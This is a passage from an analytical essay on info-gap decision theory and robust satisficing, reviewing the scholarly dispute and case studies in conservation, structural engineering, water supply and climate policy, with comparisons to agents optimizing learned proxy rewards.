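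Ben-Haim gives a foraging example in which the conditions hold. An animal is feeding at a site with a known yield and must decide when to leave for another site, whose yield is probably higher but uncertain. Suppose ten hours remain, the known site yields 10 calories an hour, and the other is estimated to yield 11, with an error scale of 1. The animal needs 90 calories to survive the night.

| Hours before moving | Estimated total | Robustness | Yield the new site must reach |
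|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 2.1 | 8.9 an hour |
| 4 | 106 | 2.7 | 8.3 an hour |

Any yield that saves an animal leaving after one hour also saves one leaving after four. Staying longer is therefore at least as safe under every distribution, although its estimated total is lower. If the animal needed more than 100 calories, it could not get enough by staying, and moving early would be safer.

The inference fails if the analyst misjudges how an option affects the uncertainty. To give one of Ben-Haim's abstract examples a setting, suppose that a repair must take no more than an hour. It takes an hour on average with one engineer and half an hour with two, and the times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones rare. The analyst doesn't know this and thinks that a second engineer makes the job less predictable, so she makes the sets for two engineers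 twice as wide. Two engineers then have a robustness of 0.5, compared with 1 for one engineer, but they finish within the hour 86% of the time, compared with 63% for one.

Ben-Haim's most general theorem covers any outcome that changes steadily with one unknown number. Under this theorem, robustness and probability rank two options the same way if and only if the info-gap sets and the true probabilities are "coherent". Coherence requires that the option more likely to succeed also have more room between its breaking point and the edge of the sets. Ben-Haim's proofs show that having more room is equivalent to being more robust. The coherence condition is therefore close to restating the theorem's conclusion, and most of the informative results come from the special cases.

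Ben-Haim suggests that agents can find coherent sets by trial and error, without knowing the probabilities, because animals and firms that happen to use coherent sets survive more often. This is plausible for a forager that eats or starves every night, but an agent with a learned reward gets no such feedback far from the reference policy.

Ben-Haim also argues that the restriction to one unknown number is less limiting than it looks, because an analyst can combine many unknowns into a single total, such as the payoff of a portfolio. But that payoff depends on which shares the investor buys, so its probabilities may differ between options, and the foraging argument no longer applies. The same problem can arise with policies. Suppose that errors follow a normal distribution, but the search for a high proxy reward has inflated C's estimate by 6 points. With R_c = 6, C still appears most robust,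 with a robustness of 1 against 0.5 for B, but its chance of success is only 50%, against 69% for B.

### The dispute among ecologists

Ecologists took up info-gap with enthusiasm. A 2006 paper co-written by the ecologist Mark Burgman recommended it as "standard practice" for planning nature reserves with computers. Sniedovich's *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2008) quotes this recommendation and objects to it at length.

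Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013), in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, reviewed the method's use in ecology and shared many of his concerns. They criticized its sensitivity to the initial estimate, its local analysis, its arbitrary error scales and its ad hoc appeals to plausibility. They also found that ecologists almost always applied the method only to uncertain parameters. An ecologist might vary a species' survival rate, for example, without checking whether the population model has the right form, or whether survival and breeding rates rise and fall together. Robustness to errors in the parameters doesn't protect against errors in these assumptions.

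Hayes and colleagues advised ecologists against using info-gap by default, but did not tell them to abandon it. They asked future users to explain why they expect it to give useful answers in their particular case. This seems about right, since only some problems meet the conditions of a proxy theorem.

Burgman had already defended the method in 2008. He argued that Sniedovich defined severe uncertainty too narrowly to be useful. He also pointed out that planners eventually have to buy a reserve or build a fence, and then they want to know how wrong their estimate can be before the plan fails. Sniedovich replied that the definition was Ben-Haim's own, and that ecologists were using info-gap to choose plans under severe uncertainty, not to check plans they had already chosen. Both have a point, because the distance to the nearest failure is worth knowing about any plan, but that doesn't make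 it a good way to rank plans when the estimate is a wild guess.

Burgman and Helen Regan defended info-gap again in 2014, in a letter to the journal *Ecological Applications* that answered some of Sniedovich's criticisms. Sniedovich (2014), in *Response to Burgman and Regan*, argued that there was no gap left to fill, because the radius of stability and Wald's maxmin had filled it decades earlier. Even if they had, info-gap could still be useful. David Fox (2014), in *Information-gap decision theory creates a gap in ecological applications*, also disagreed with Burgman and Regan, though he expressed deep respect for them.

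The argument has changed little since then. Ben-Haim contributed a chapter on info-gap to a 2019 book about decisions under deep (that is, severe) uncertainty. Sniedovich revived his campaign at the end of 2021 and reviewed the chapter in January 2022, acknowledging that most of his points were not new. His main complaint was that the chapter ignored the published criticism and never mentioned the radius of stability.

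Sniedovich wants analysts to examine the whole range of possibilities, or at least a representative sample. This global analysis would expose D's weakness and doesn't need a best guess, but like info-gap it needs a scale, because the analyst has to decide what counts as representative. If u can lie anywhere from 1 to 1,000, D is good enough on 2% of an evenly spaced sample, but on 16% of a sample evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 1 to 10 counts as much as the step from 100 to 1,000.

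### Is robust satisficing a norm of rational choice?

In 2011 the psychologist Barry Schwartz, with Ben-Haim and Clifford Dacso, proposed robust satisficing as a standard of rational choice. When people don't know the probabilities, or know them only imprecisely, Schwartz and his co-authors think it reasonable to maximize "the robustness to uncertainty of a satisfactory outcome" instead of utility. Sniedovich (2010) briefly dismissed this in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*. He thought he had already debunked info-gap, and he called the wider debate between satisficing and optimizing pointless.

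Mogensen and Thorstad quote the proposal and are more sympathetic to the general idea. They examine Robust Decision Making instead of info-gap. It counts the possible futures, or the possible sets of probabilities, under which a policy does well enough. Robust Decision Making doesn't start from a best guess, so the locality objection doesn't apply to it.

Mogensen and Thorstad start with the philosopher John Broome's advice that governments facing climate change should settle on best-guess probabilities and maximize expected value. They think robustness is appealing because the policy that does best on the best guess may do terribly on other probabilities that the evidence hasn't ruled out. Maxmin doesn't fully answer this worry, because it considers only the most pessimistic probabilities. If two tax policies do about equally badly in the worst case but one does much better in moderate conditions,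 a maxmin planner will ignore that advantage, while a planner who counts the cases in which each policy does well enough will take it into account.

Counting the possible probabilities under which a policy does well is also a problem, because the planner has to weight them, and these weights look like probabilities themselves. Suppose the evidence allows either a 20% or an 80% chance of severe climate damage. A planner who thinks these two figures equally likely to be right should believe the chance is 50%, and can then maximize expected value after all.

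Mogensen and Thorstad suggest avoiding this difficulty by saying that the right response to poor evidence may be an imprecise opinion. In that case neither 20% nor 80% is the correct figure, so the weights aren't probabilities of being correct. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade. Researchers often describe the probabilities as unknown, which implies that there is a correct figure. This reply is also unavailable to a planner who counts possible futures, because exactly one of those futures will happen. Info-gap avoids the difficulty because it counts nothing, but to do so it must rely on a best guess and a scale for errors.

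Mogensen and Thorstad defend settling for "good enough" by comparing it to approval voting. The rival rule chooses the policy that comes out best under the most probabilities, like an election in which each voter picks one candidate. Suppose 40% of voters want a carbon tax alone and 60% want a tax combined with a subsidy. The combination wins. But if the ballot lists two versions of the combination and its supporters divide evenly, each version gets 30% and the tax alone wins.

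Approval voting avoids this, because voters can approve both versions. This matters for planners, who can divide any policy into as many variants as they like, and presumably matters even more for an agent that compares thousands of nearly identical policies. But the advantage depends on a fixed threshold for "good enough". Robust Decision Making usually defines "good enough" as close to the best option available, so adding an option can still make the winning option lose.

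The voting argument supports robust satisficing over one rival, but it doesn't show that a planner should give up expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad also concede that voting methods that need no threshold may be better than approval voting, which they consider the most serious obstacle to justifying robust satisficing. There is also no track record to settle the matter, because the policies they have in mind will take decades or centuries to play out.

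The argument against relying on a single best guess still holds, but it supports cautious methods in general, including maxmin and entropic risk, rather than satisficing in particular. The proxy theorems do favour robust satisficing when the decision maker faces a real threshold and the problem meets the theorems' conditions. But a decision maker who wants the best chance of reaching a threshold is already maximizing expected utility, with a utility of 1 for reaching it and 0 for missing it. Under those conditions, robust satisficing is a valuable way to maximize expected utility without knowing the probabilities, but it isn't the alternative to maximizing that Schwartz and his co-authors proposed.

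How useful this is depends on whether the threshold separates outcomes that differ in kind. Mogensen and Thorstad give the example of a runaway greenhouse effect that makes the Earth uninhabitable. This would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, so its shortfall from the best available outcome can't be what makes it one. A planner who mainly wants to avoid such an outcome has good reason to set a fixed R_c, whether or not satisficing is rational in general.

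## What does the record in conservation show?

Conservation managers often face real thresholds, such as a population too small to recover, and rarely have enough data to estimate probabilities. Many have tried info-gap for these reasons. Most of the published work demonstrates the method on a model. Some papers also apply another rule to the same problem, which shows where the two rules disagree but not which is right. Finding out would require acting on an info-gap recommendation and following the results, which no published conservation case seems to do. A failed attempt to save a rhinoceros and the replanting of a burnt water catchment come close.

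### The Sumatran rhinoceros

By the mid-1980s, the Sumatran rhinoceros survived only in a few small groups in South-East Asia. *Managing critically endangered species* (Maguire, Seal and Brussard 1987) used decision analysis to compare ways of saving it and found that captive breeding had the highest expected utility. Conservationists tried captive breeding, but numbers did not increase, and catching wild rhinos seriously harmed at least some of the remaining populations.

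Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2005), in *Robust Decision-Making under Severe Uncertainty for Conservation Management*, used info-gap to re-examine the problem. They reduced it to three options and four possible causes of decline, and defined the utility of an option as the chance that the population would last another 30 years. They chose the numbers by judgement, to illustrate the method.

| Cause of decline | Probability | Survival with translocation | Survival with a new reserve | Survival with captive breeding |
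|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poaching | 10% | 30% | 25% | 90% |
| Loss of habitat | 30% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Demographic accidents | 50% | 5% | 9% | 1% |
| Disease | 10% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Average | | 9.5% | 14% | 19.5% |

(Demographic accidents are strokes of bad luck that can finish off a small population, such as several years in which only males are born.)

A plain maximizer picks captive breeding. But nearly half of captive breeding's average comes from a single figure, the 90% chance of survival if the threat is poaching. If that figure were 35%, captive breeding would tie with the reserve.

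Regan and colleagues allowed every number in the table to be wrong by up to the same fraction h, as long as the four probabilities still added up to one. At h = 0.2, the 90% could be as low as 72%, and the chance that demographic accidents are the main threat could be as high as 60%.

In the worst case, all the survival figures fall by the fraction h. Probability also shifts from the other three causes to demographic accidents, where captive breeding and the reserve both do worst. The average chance of survival, in percentage points, is then

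- (1 − h)(19.5 − 18.5h) for captive breeding
- (1 − h)(14 − 5h) for a new reserve.

The reserve loses less as h grows because it does almost as well against demographic accidents as against disease. Setting each formula equal to the threshold and solving for h gives the robustness.

| Lowest acceptable chance of survival | Robustness of translocation | Robustness of a new reserve | Robustness of captive breeding | Choice |
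|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.51 | Reserve |
| 7% | 0.19 | 0.413 | 0.411 | Reserve, barely |
| 12% | 0 | 0.11 | 0.22 | Captive breeding |
| 28% | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Regan and colleagues make the same recommendations at 7%, 12% and 28%, but the rest of their account doesn't match their own table and formulas. They say the curves for captive breeding and the reserve cross at an h of about 0.15, but by the formulas they cross at 0.41. They also call the reserve the best option over most of the range of uncertainty. By the formulas, a manager should choose it only if a 7% chance of survival would be good enough, which few conservationists would accept. Captive breeding, which failed, is by the same formulas the better choice for anyone who wants higher odds.

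The other rules also give different answers for this table. Maxmin, with h fixed in advance, picks captive breeding if h is below 0.41 and the reserve if h is above it. An older form of maxmin ignores the probabilities and compares the worst figure in each column. It picks the reserve, whose worst figure is 9%, compared with 5% for translocation and 1% for captive breeding. Minimax regret picks captive breeding, which is never more than 8 points behind the best option, while the reserve is 65 points behind if the threat is poaching. Entropic risk, applied to the table as it stands, switches from captive breeding to the reserve when β falls below about 43 points.

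The failure of captive breeding does not necessarily support caution, because Regan and colleagues give five possible explanations for it. The numbers might have been wrong. The analysis might have left out an important threat, treated overlapping threats as separate, or ignored changes over time. Or the numbers might have been right and the rhinos unlucky, since a plan with a 19.5% chance of survival will probably fail. Regan and colleagues also wrote after the failure and did not try to reproduce the original analysis. The case is therefore a comparison of methods on one problem and cannot show that the reserve would have done better.

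*Robust Conservation Decision-Making* examines how to divide limited funds for protecting Sumatran tigers from poachers in an Indonesian national park. It finds that robustness can require triage, in which managers give up on some of what they hoped to protect to save the rest.

### Pines or native trees

In January 2003, bushfires around Canberra destroyed most of the pine plantations in the Australian Capital Territory, including those in the Lower Cotter Catchment, which drains into one of the city's reservoirs. Consultants advised the government to replant about 80% of its forest estate with commercial pines and the rest with native species. *Risks of fire and the management of catchments for timber production* (Lindenmayer and McCarthy, 2005) compared the two kinds of planting using info-gap decision theory.

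Pines cost $2,000 a hectare to plant and bring in money from timber, unless they burn first. Native trees earn nothing from timber and cost an estimated $6,000 a hectare, but they may leave more water in the streams. The value of pines therefore depends on how often fires occur, and the value of native trees on how much extra water they provide. The best guesses were a fire every 40 years and extra water equivalent to 50 millimetres of rain a year, worth $250 a hectare. But climate change might bring a fire every 20 years, and the extra water might be negligible.

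Lindenmayer and McCarthy measured both errors on a scale from 0, the best guess, to 1, the bad case. One possible threshold they used was breaking even over 100 years, with future money discounted at 4% a year. Pines meet that threshold if fires are at least 35 years apart, which is a robustness of 0.25. The consultants' estimate of the cost of native planting was high by Australian standards, and some native trees were already growing back on their own, so they also tried a cost of $4,000. Their inputs imply roughly the following values.

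| Cost of native planting | Robustness of pines | Robustness of native trees | Pines in the bad case | Native trees in the bad case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 a hectare | 0.25 | 0.02 | −$2,600 | −$6,000 |
| $4,000 a hectare | 0.25 | 0.35 | −$2,600 | −$4,000 |

At $6,000, the two options are almost equal on the best guesses, but pines are much more robust and lose less in the bad case. At $4,000, native trees are better on both the best guesses and robust satisficing. A maxmin planner who allowed for the whole range of error would still choose pines, because native trees lose the entire cost of planting if they provide no extra water. A robust satisficer who wants to break even ignores this difference, since both options miss the threshold in the bad case. If the government could tolerate a loss of $3,000 a hectare, pines would always meet the threshold within this range, and the robust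 satisficer would choose them too.

The info-gap recommendation depends on the cost of native planting, but Lindenmayer and McCarthy did not include that cost among the uncertain quantities. They varied it separately and stressed how sensitive the choice was to it. A planner who had computed robustness only at $6,000 would have concluded that pines were the safe choice, and could not have seen from the robustness figure that this conclusion depended on the cost.

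### What happened to the catchment

The government chose native vegetation. According to the ACT Government's 2018 evaluation, *The Heroic and the Dammed*, the fires and a long drought prompted the decision, which was meant to protect the reservoir's water quality. Lindenmayer and McCarthy had priced the quantity of water but not its quality, which they mentioned only as another reason to favour native trees. There is no sign that their analysis influenced the government.

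Volunteers and park staff had planted more than 300,000 seedlings from 62 native species by 2017, when the government published a progress report, *Government Response to AG Report No 3 of 2015*. The ACT Audit Office's *Restoration of the Lower Cotter Catchment* (2015) found that water quality was steadily improving and vegetation had recovered better than expected. Of the 29 actions in the government's plan, the agencies had completed 17 and partly completed 8.

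The audit also found that serious risks remained. Heavy rain still muddied the water, and three areas of unmanaged pines had become a fire hazard. Another fire followed by heavy rain could overwhelm the structures that keep sediment out of the reservoir.

This is the closest the conservation record comes to a decision that someone followed up. The decision matches info-gap's recommendation at the lower planting cost, but the government reached it for other reasons, and a plain maximizer using the same cost figures would have made the same choice. Nobody replanted a comparable catchment mainly with pines, so the audit can't show which choice was better. The results so far also cover a period without a second great fire, so they don't really test how robust the choice of trees was.

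### When the safest plan is to look less carefully

Barrow Island, off Western Australia, is a nature reserve with a natural gas plant. The operators must watch for invasive species that arrive with cargo, including the Asian house gecko. In *Cost-effective surveillance of invasive species using info-gap theory*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) asked how large a gecko population the surveillance should be designed to detect. A programme designed to detect 8 geckos must have an 80% chance of finding at least one when there are 8 on the island.

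Surveillance is cheaper if the target population is larger, because larger populations are easier to find. With a target of 8, the estimated cost is A$11,143 a year. This estimate depends on 40 uncertain numbers, many of which came from expert judgement. If any of them could be wrong by more than 37.5%, the worst-case cost would exceed A$40,000. With a target of 20, the cost would stay below A$38,572 even with errors of up to 50%.

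Liu, Wang and colleagues compared targets of 6, 8, 10 and 20. The target of 20 had the lowest estimated cost and was the most robust at every budget. Its worst-case cost is therefore the lowest at every horizon of uncertainty, so maxmin would choose it too. The study demonstrates the method but doesn't help us choose between the rules.

It does show that all the rules depend on the cost formula. Raising the target above 20 would cut the cost and increase the robustness further, and a programme that hardly looked for geckos would stay within almost any budget, however wrong the estimates were. Liu, Wang and colleagues advise against a higher target because the geckos might become well established before anyone noticed them. The cost formula leaves out that danger, so the researchers used their own judgement to set the limit. An agent with the formula as its proxy reward would have no such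 judgement, and robustness to errors in 40 numbers would not make up for the omission.

### How the analyst models the errors

A study of the Jonkershoek Valley in South Africa shows how much the error scales matter in practice. Chisholm and Wintle (2012), in *Choosing ecosystem service investments that are robust to uncertainty across multiple parameters*, compared conserving the native shrubland, fynbos, with planting pines, treating the prices of carbon and water as uncertain.

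When Chisholm and Wintle assumed that both prices were equally uncertain in percentage terms, the robustness curves crossed, with conservation more robust for demanding thresholds and pines for modest ones. The option that is more robust at the most demanding thresholds has the highest estimate, so a plain maximizer would conserve the fynbos. A maxmin planner would conserve it only when allowing for small errors, and would otherwise choose the plantation, which was the more cautious option here.

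When Chisholm and Wintle let the carbon price be much more uncertain than the water price, conservation became the more robust investment. They had changed only the relative sizes of the errors and kept the same best guesses. They advise future users to include everything they know about those sizes, or at least to justify treating them as equal.

All these studies allow for errors in a formula's numbers but not in its form. In *Managing Uncertainty in Decision Making for Conservation Biology*, Ben-Haim (2023) says this is typical of conservation work, as Hayes and colleagues had found a decade earlier. He also allows for errors in the shape of a function, using an endangered plant as his example. Such errors matter more for learned rewards, because the whole reward function is an estimate, not just a few numbers in a trusted formula.

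### Passive errors and errors that a search finds

Like an agent with a learned reward, a conservation manager has few data and often no time to collect more. *Managing uncertainty in movement knowledge for environmental decisions* recommends info-gap for this situation, when a decision depends on how animals move and hardly anyone has studied their movement. More research isn't always worth the money. For koalas, it would be worthwhile only if managers had an extremely large budget and a long time to act.

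Conservation planners and AI developers are both unsure about values as well as facts. Regan and colleagues ask whose utilities a rescue plan should serve, since the agency that pays, the manager, the governing party and the public may want different things. Even if they agreed, they could measure success by the chance of survival, population size or money spent. Developers face the same questions when they decide whose comparisons to collect and what to ask.

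But a manager can usually find out later how a plan turned out. For example, engineers can measure how muddy a reservoir is, no matter which trees grow around it. An agent with a learned reward, however, can't observe the true reward directly.

The errors also arise differently. An agent that optimizes a learned reward searches many options and tends to pick one with an inflated estimate, so the size of its error depends on how widely it searches. The errors in the conservation studies mostly did not come from such a search. Someone may have been too optimistic about captive breeding, but no program then searched thousands of other rescue plans for one with an even more inflated estimate.

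Suppose several options are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, with each option's error scale as the standard deviation. The table gives the average error in the estimate of the highest-scoring option.

| Number of options compared | Average overestimate of the winner, in error scales |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

With R_c = 3, policy C has a robustness of 1.5. If C was the best of three such options, its average overestimate would be 0.85 error scales, which it can tolerate. If it was the best of 1,000, the average overestimate would be 3.2 error scales, or about 19 points, and C would very probably miss the threshold. Its robustness would be 1.5 in both cases because the calculation doesn't depend on how the agent found C.

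A robustness of 0.4 for a rhino reserve doesn't offer the same protection as a robustness of 0.4 for a policy that won a long search. The conservation record can show how the rules perform when a manager compares a handful of plans that people drew up in advance, but it provides little evidence about how they perform for an agent that generates its own options and keeps the ones that score best.

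Reserve design comes closest to that case. Planners use computers to search for the best combination of sites, and the search tends to favour sites where surveys have overstated the wildlife. *Planning for robust reserve networks using uncertainty analysis* (2006) builds info-gap into the search and shows that standard optimization methods can still find robust designs. Using info-gap gives planners a reason to avoid sites with doubtful data. But planners can choose only among existing sites, and looking at more combinations doesn't make the survey of any site worse. A language model can write answers unlike any that people have compared, and the reward model is least reliable on those answers.

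## What does the record in engineering and resource planning show?

Engineers tend to have better formulas than conservationists, and they can search thousands of designs by computer, which makes their situation closer to that of an agent that generates its own options. Some have also applied both info-gap and a rival method to the same problem. Most of these studies compare designs only on a model, but researchers have tested the fragility rule on data they held back from the analysis.

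### Stiffening a structure

Large earthquakes are rare and every building is different, so engineers have few records for estimating probabilities. *Info-gap Robust Design with Load and Model Uncertainties* (Takewaki and Ben-Haim, 2005) therefore applies info-gap to a series of simplified structures.

In one of them, the designer chooses the stiffness k of a structure of mass m so as to keep a penalty low:

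penalty = γ²c²/(4mk) + k/m.

The first term penalizes damping, and the second penalizes a high natural frequency. The damping coefficient c measures how strongly the structure resists motion, and γ is the weight given to damping. Increasing the stiffness k reduces the first term but increases the second. If the estimate of c is right, the penalty is lowest at k = γc/2.

But damping is hard to measure. If the designer will accept a penalty x times the lowest predicted one, the most robust stiffness is x times the stiffness that minimizes the predicted penalty. Its robustness is x − 1, compared with √(2x − 1) − 1 for the penalty-minimizing design.

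| Accepted penalty (lowest predicted = 1) | Most robust stiffness (optimizer's = 1) | Its predicted penalty | Its robustness | Robustness of the optimizer's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.02 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.08 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

A designer who accepts a penalty of 1.5 makes the structure 50% stiffer. The predicted penalty rises by 8%, but the structure can tolerate a damping coefficient 50% above the estimate instead of 41%. A maxmin designer who allowed for errors of up to 50% would choose the same stiffness. Takewaki and Ben-Haim write that any design which optimizes performance minimizes robustness. Their claim is another instance of zeroing, and it applies only to the first row of the table.

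In their largest example, they compare two ways of distributing the same total stiffness in a six-storey building where both the damping and the strength of the ground motion are uncertain. One gives every storey 17%, and the other gives the ground storey 23%, with the share decreasing at each storey to 7% at the top.

Takewaki and Ben-Haim compare the buildings by adding up the variances of each floor's shift relative to the floor below. On the best estimates, the two perform almost equally well. But if the damping may be 30% weaker than estimated and the ground motion 30% stronger, the worst-case total is 0.0066 square metres for the tapered building and 0.0076 for the even one, a difference of 13%. The tapered building was more robust at every limit they tried, so maxmin would choose it too.

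Each kind of error has its own horizon of uncertainty, so the analysis doesn't require deciding how much damping error is equivalent to a given error in the ground motion. Allowing for ground motion another 10% stronger reduces the tolerance for damping error by only 0.6 percentage points.

A two-storey example shows that robustness figures can make an improvement look trivial. Adding 25% more stiffness raises the robustness only from 0.287 to 0.296 when the limit on movement is fixed. But if the robustness is instead fixed at 0.32, the same change reduces the guaranteed variance of the movement by 10%. A client who saw only the robustness figures might well decide against paying for the extra stiffness.

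### Water for Sussex

English water companies must plan for droughts decades away without knowing how climate change will affect the rivers. They usually make one best estimate of supply and demand, then add a safety margin. Roach, Kapelan and colleagues tested two alternatives on a model of the Sussex North supply zone, in England's dry south-east, in *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management*.

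A plan was a set of new water sources, such as a reservoir, a desalination plant or a pipeline, with a starting decade for each. The researchers tested the plans against 288 possible 50-year futures, which combined 72 series of river flows with four levels of demand.

They based the threshold on how the existing system would have performed with the river flows of the previous 50 years. It would have fallen short on 20 of the 18,263 days, by a total of 388 million litres. Multiplying the share of days by the total shortfall gives a risk score of 0.425. Customers had found the service acceptable, so a plan was good enough in a given future if it scored 0.425 or less.

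Roach and colleagues call info-gap's rival robust optimization, but it isn't maxmin. It counts the futures in which a plan is good enough, and a search algorithm looks for the cheapest plan at each count. For info-gap, they ranked the flows and the demands by severity and started from the median of each. They then moved outwards from one future to its neighbours for as long as the plan was good enough, and counted the futures they had reached. (This is a variant of the method. Ordinary info-gap would report the distance to the nearest failure.)

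The info-gap plans cost more at every level of robustness. Robustness to even 2% of the futures cost more than £60 million, because some difficult futures lay very close to the starting point.

A plan's failure in one future can also keep the info-gap search from reaching others in which the plan would succeed. Suppose one future has a moderate drought in its first decade and the next has a worse drought in its fourth. A plan that adds water late copes with the second future but not the first, so the search may stop before it reaches the second. The same weakness made option E look fragile because of one small region of failure.

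As a result, the info-gap plans often began with a large reservoir, which would supply 26 million litres a day and cost £47.8 million to build. The rival plans more often began with a plant that reuses treated wastewater, which would supply 19 million litres a day for £36.7 million, and added smaller sources later. Several projects appeared in both sets of plans, and every plan that scored above 60% included a new intake on the River Arun and a pipeline to refill an existing reservoir.

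The higher cost comes partly from the scoring. Info-gap counts only some of the futures in which a plan is good enough, so no plan can score higher under info-gap than under the full count. Info-gap would therefore look at least as expensive unless its search found better plans. The early reservoir might still be worth its cost in a drought unlike any in the 288 futures, but Roach and colleagues did not test the plans on new droughts.

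Roach and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by moving it from the median to a milder and then a harsher future. Plans that scored above 50% hardly changed, because a region that large contains all three starting points. This is somewhat reassuring for info-gap users who worry about their best guess, but the researchers expect the starting point to matter more when the range of possible futures is wider.

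Both methods recommended adding more water, and sooner, than the company planned. By 2015 the company had built the Arun intake, but it had scheduled the wastewater plant for 2026. Roach and colleagues suggest that planning for a single future hides the risk of an early drought, and that five-year planning cycles encourage companies to put off large projects.

Roach and colleagues also report that Matrosov, Woods and Harou, who compared info-gap with Robust Decision Making for water planning in 2013, found that the two methods chose different plans. They discuss a common shortcut in which analysts save time by increasing all the errors together, which skips combinations such as a severe drought with ordinary demand. The shortcut is harmless if the worst case always occurs when every error is at its largest. Series of river flows don't have such a simple order, so Roach and colleagues checked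 the combinations separately.

### Climate policy

The methods gave more similar results for greenhouse gas emissions. Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, used info-gap and Robust Decision Making to compare possible emissions paths. Their economic model of the climate includes a possible collapse of the North Atlantic's overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. The collapse begins if carbon dioxide passes an unknown level.

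Hall and colleagues found that the two methods led to "similar but not identical policy recommendations". They traced the differences to how each method orders its analysis, treats gains and losses, and uses imprecise probabilities.

In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, Sniedovich reviewed a 2011 draft of the study. The draft compared four strategies across 2,662 possible states of the world, which gives only 10,648 outcomes. Sniedovich asks why anyone would search outwards from a best guess when a computer could check them all. His objection is fair, since the main justification for a local analysis is that a full one is impractical. But the similar recommendations suggest that the local analysis did little harm in this case.

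He also objects to the draft's claim that neither method strictly ranks the options, quoting Ben-Haim's instruction to choose the most robust option. The draft uses robustness curves to show policymakers the trade-offs, and this modest use is easier to defend. A government that sees where two curves cross can ask whether its needs lie above or below that point.

Hall had defended info-gap differently in earlier work on flood risk. Sniedovich quotes a 2009 paper by Hall and Harvey that assumes values become "increasingly unlikely" the further they lie from the estimate. The British flood-risk report of the same year found this assumption paradoxical.

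In *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012) used a similar model and found that more robust strategies cut emissions more in the near term. As with the water plans, robustness costs money early, and the planner gets nothing back if the best guess turns out to be right.

### Tests on new data

Operations researchers call the tendency to choose overrated options the optimizer's curse. The usual remedy is distributionally robust optimization, which applies maxmin to all probability distributions within some radius r of the data. Long and colleagues offered the fragility rule as an alternative, in which the user chooses a target instead of r.

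A radius can be hard to interpret because the same radius can allow very different errors in different models. Ramachandra and colleagues give an example with a cost of (z − 1)², where z can't be negative and the best guess is 0. If a radius of 1 means that z is at most 1, the worst possible cost is 1. In the distributional version, a radius of 1 limits the average squared distance from the guess to 1. This allows z to be 100 with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and 0 otherwise, which raises the average cost to 1.98. Rarer and larger errors bring it close to 2. A target of "an average cost of no more than 1.5" means the same thing in both models.

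Ramachandra and colleagues credit the fragility rule with better results on new data. They also cite a 2021 study of prediction problems, in which the rule generally beat robust optimization on well-known data sets. The study's researchers chose both the target and the radius by cross-validation, which meant holding back part of the data, trying many settings and keeping the one that did best on the held-back part.

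This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that targets are easier to set, because the settings for both rules were chosen from data rather than by a manager's judgement. The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers, since Melvyn Sim co-wrote the original work, the 2021 study and the paper that reports them.

Ramachandra and colleagues also tested the fragility rule on investment portfolios. The investor in their test wants to maximize expected exponential utility, which ranks portfolios exactly as entropic risk does. Some competing methods maximized this utility directly, using a distribution estimated from past returns. The fragility rule did significantly better on new data.

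So an investor can be very averse to risk and still choose badly by trusting the wrong distribution. The test did not include an entropic-risk maximizer that also allowed for errors in the estimated distribution, so it shows a weakness in one way of using the rule rather than in the rule itself.

### Turning fragility into a probability

Fragility limits the loss per unit of error but does not indicate how large the error is likely to be. The conformal scores of Zhao and colleagues provide an estimate by measuring a predictor's errors on held-back cases.

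If 95% of the scores are below some number η, a new case of the same kind has about a 95% chance of scoring below η. So with a fragility of k, there is about a 95% chance that the cost will be at most kη above the target.

Suppose a grocer has a cost target of $1,000 and a stocking plan with a fragility of $5 per crate of forecast error. If 95% of past forecasts were within 20 crates of actual demand, the cost has about a 95% chance of staying at or below $1,100.

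A maxmin agent can set its radius from the same data, so a user can start from either a target or a required reliability. Zhao and colleagues prove that, under standard convexity conditions, the two approaches produce the same set of decisions as the target and radius vary, provided that uncertainty affects only the objective and not the constraints.

If the error scales are again standard deviations of normal distributions, a maxmin agent that has to guarantee its reward with 95% reliability allows for h = 1.64. Of the three policies, it picks B, which guarantees 3.7 points.

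| Reliability required by maxmin | Targets for which the fragility rule agrees | Choice | Fragility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 89% | 7 to 12 | C | 6 |
| 89% to 99.9% | 4 to 7 | B | 2 |
| Above 99.9% | Below 4 | A | 1 |

The match changes in steps because many targets lead to the same choice. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in one of their experiments.

They also show that fragility is the reward lost per unit increase in the radius h, which is 2 points for B. To find how much reward extra reliability takes away, the user divides the fragility by the density of the error scores at that radius. With B, one more percentage point of reliability lowers the reward by about 0.2 points at 95% and 0.75 at 99%. The loss is larger at 99% because larger errors are rarer, so the radius has to grow more to cover another percentage point of them.

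In a test of choosing how much of each item to pack into a limited space, their framework earned between 23% and 98% more than two older ways of building an uncertainty set from past cases. On average, its protection against uncertainty reduced earnings only slightly compared with an optimizer that treated its forecasts as correct. In a second test, with data from an online grocer, the framework made stocking plans more reliable and reduced operating costs.

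Zhao and colleagues advise users to start with a good forecast. They also found that training a second model to predict the size of each error can make results worse, because that model adds its own noise. For the same reason, a designer may do better with a rough error scale shared by several policies than with a precise-looking one for each policy.

### Where the target comes from

The case for robust satisficing depends partly on the claim that people know what they need better than they know how wrong they might be. Customers in Sussex had lived with a certain level of risk for decades, so the planners had a target before they began. Even then, Roach and colleagues expect the choice of target to strongly influence which plans rank best.

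Structural engineers seem to be less sure of their targets. According to Takewaki and Ben-Haim, they usually choose the threshold only after the analysis shows how much robustness is available at each level of performance, and what they would have to give up for it. An engineer who works this way has to decide how much robustness is enough, which is close to choosing a radius.

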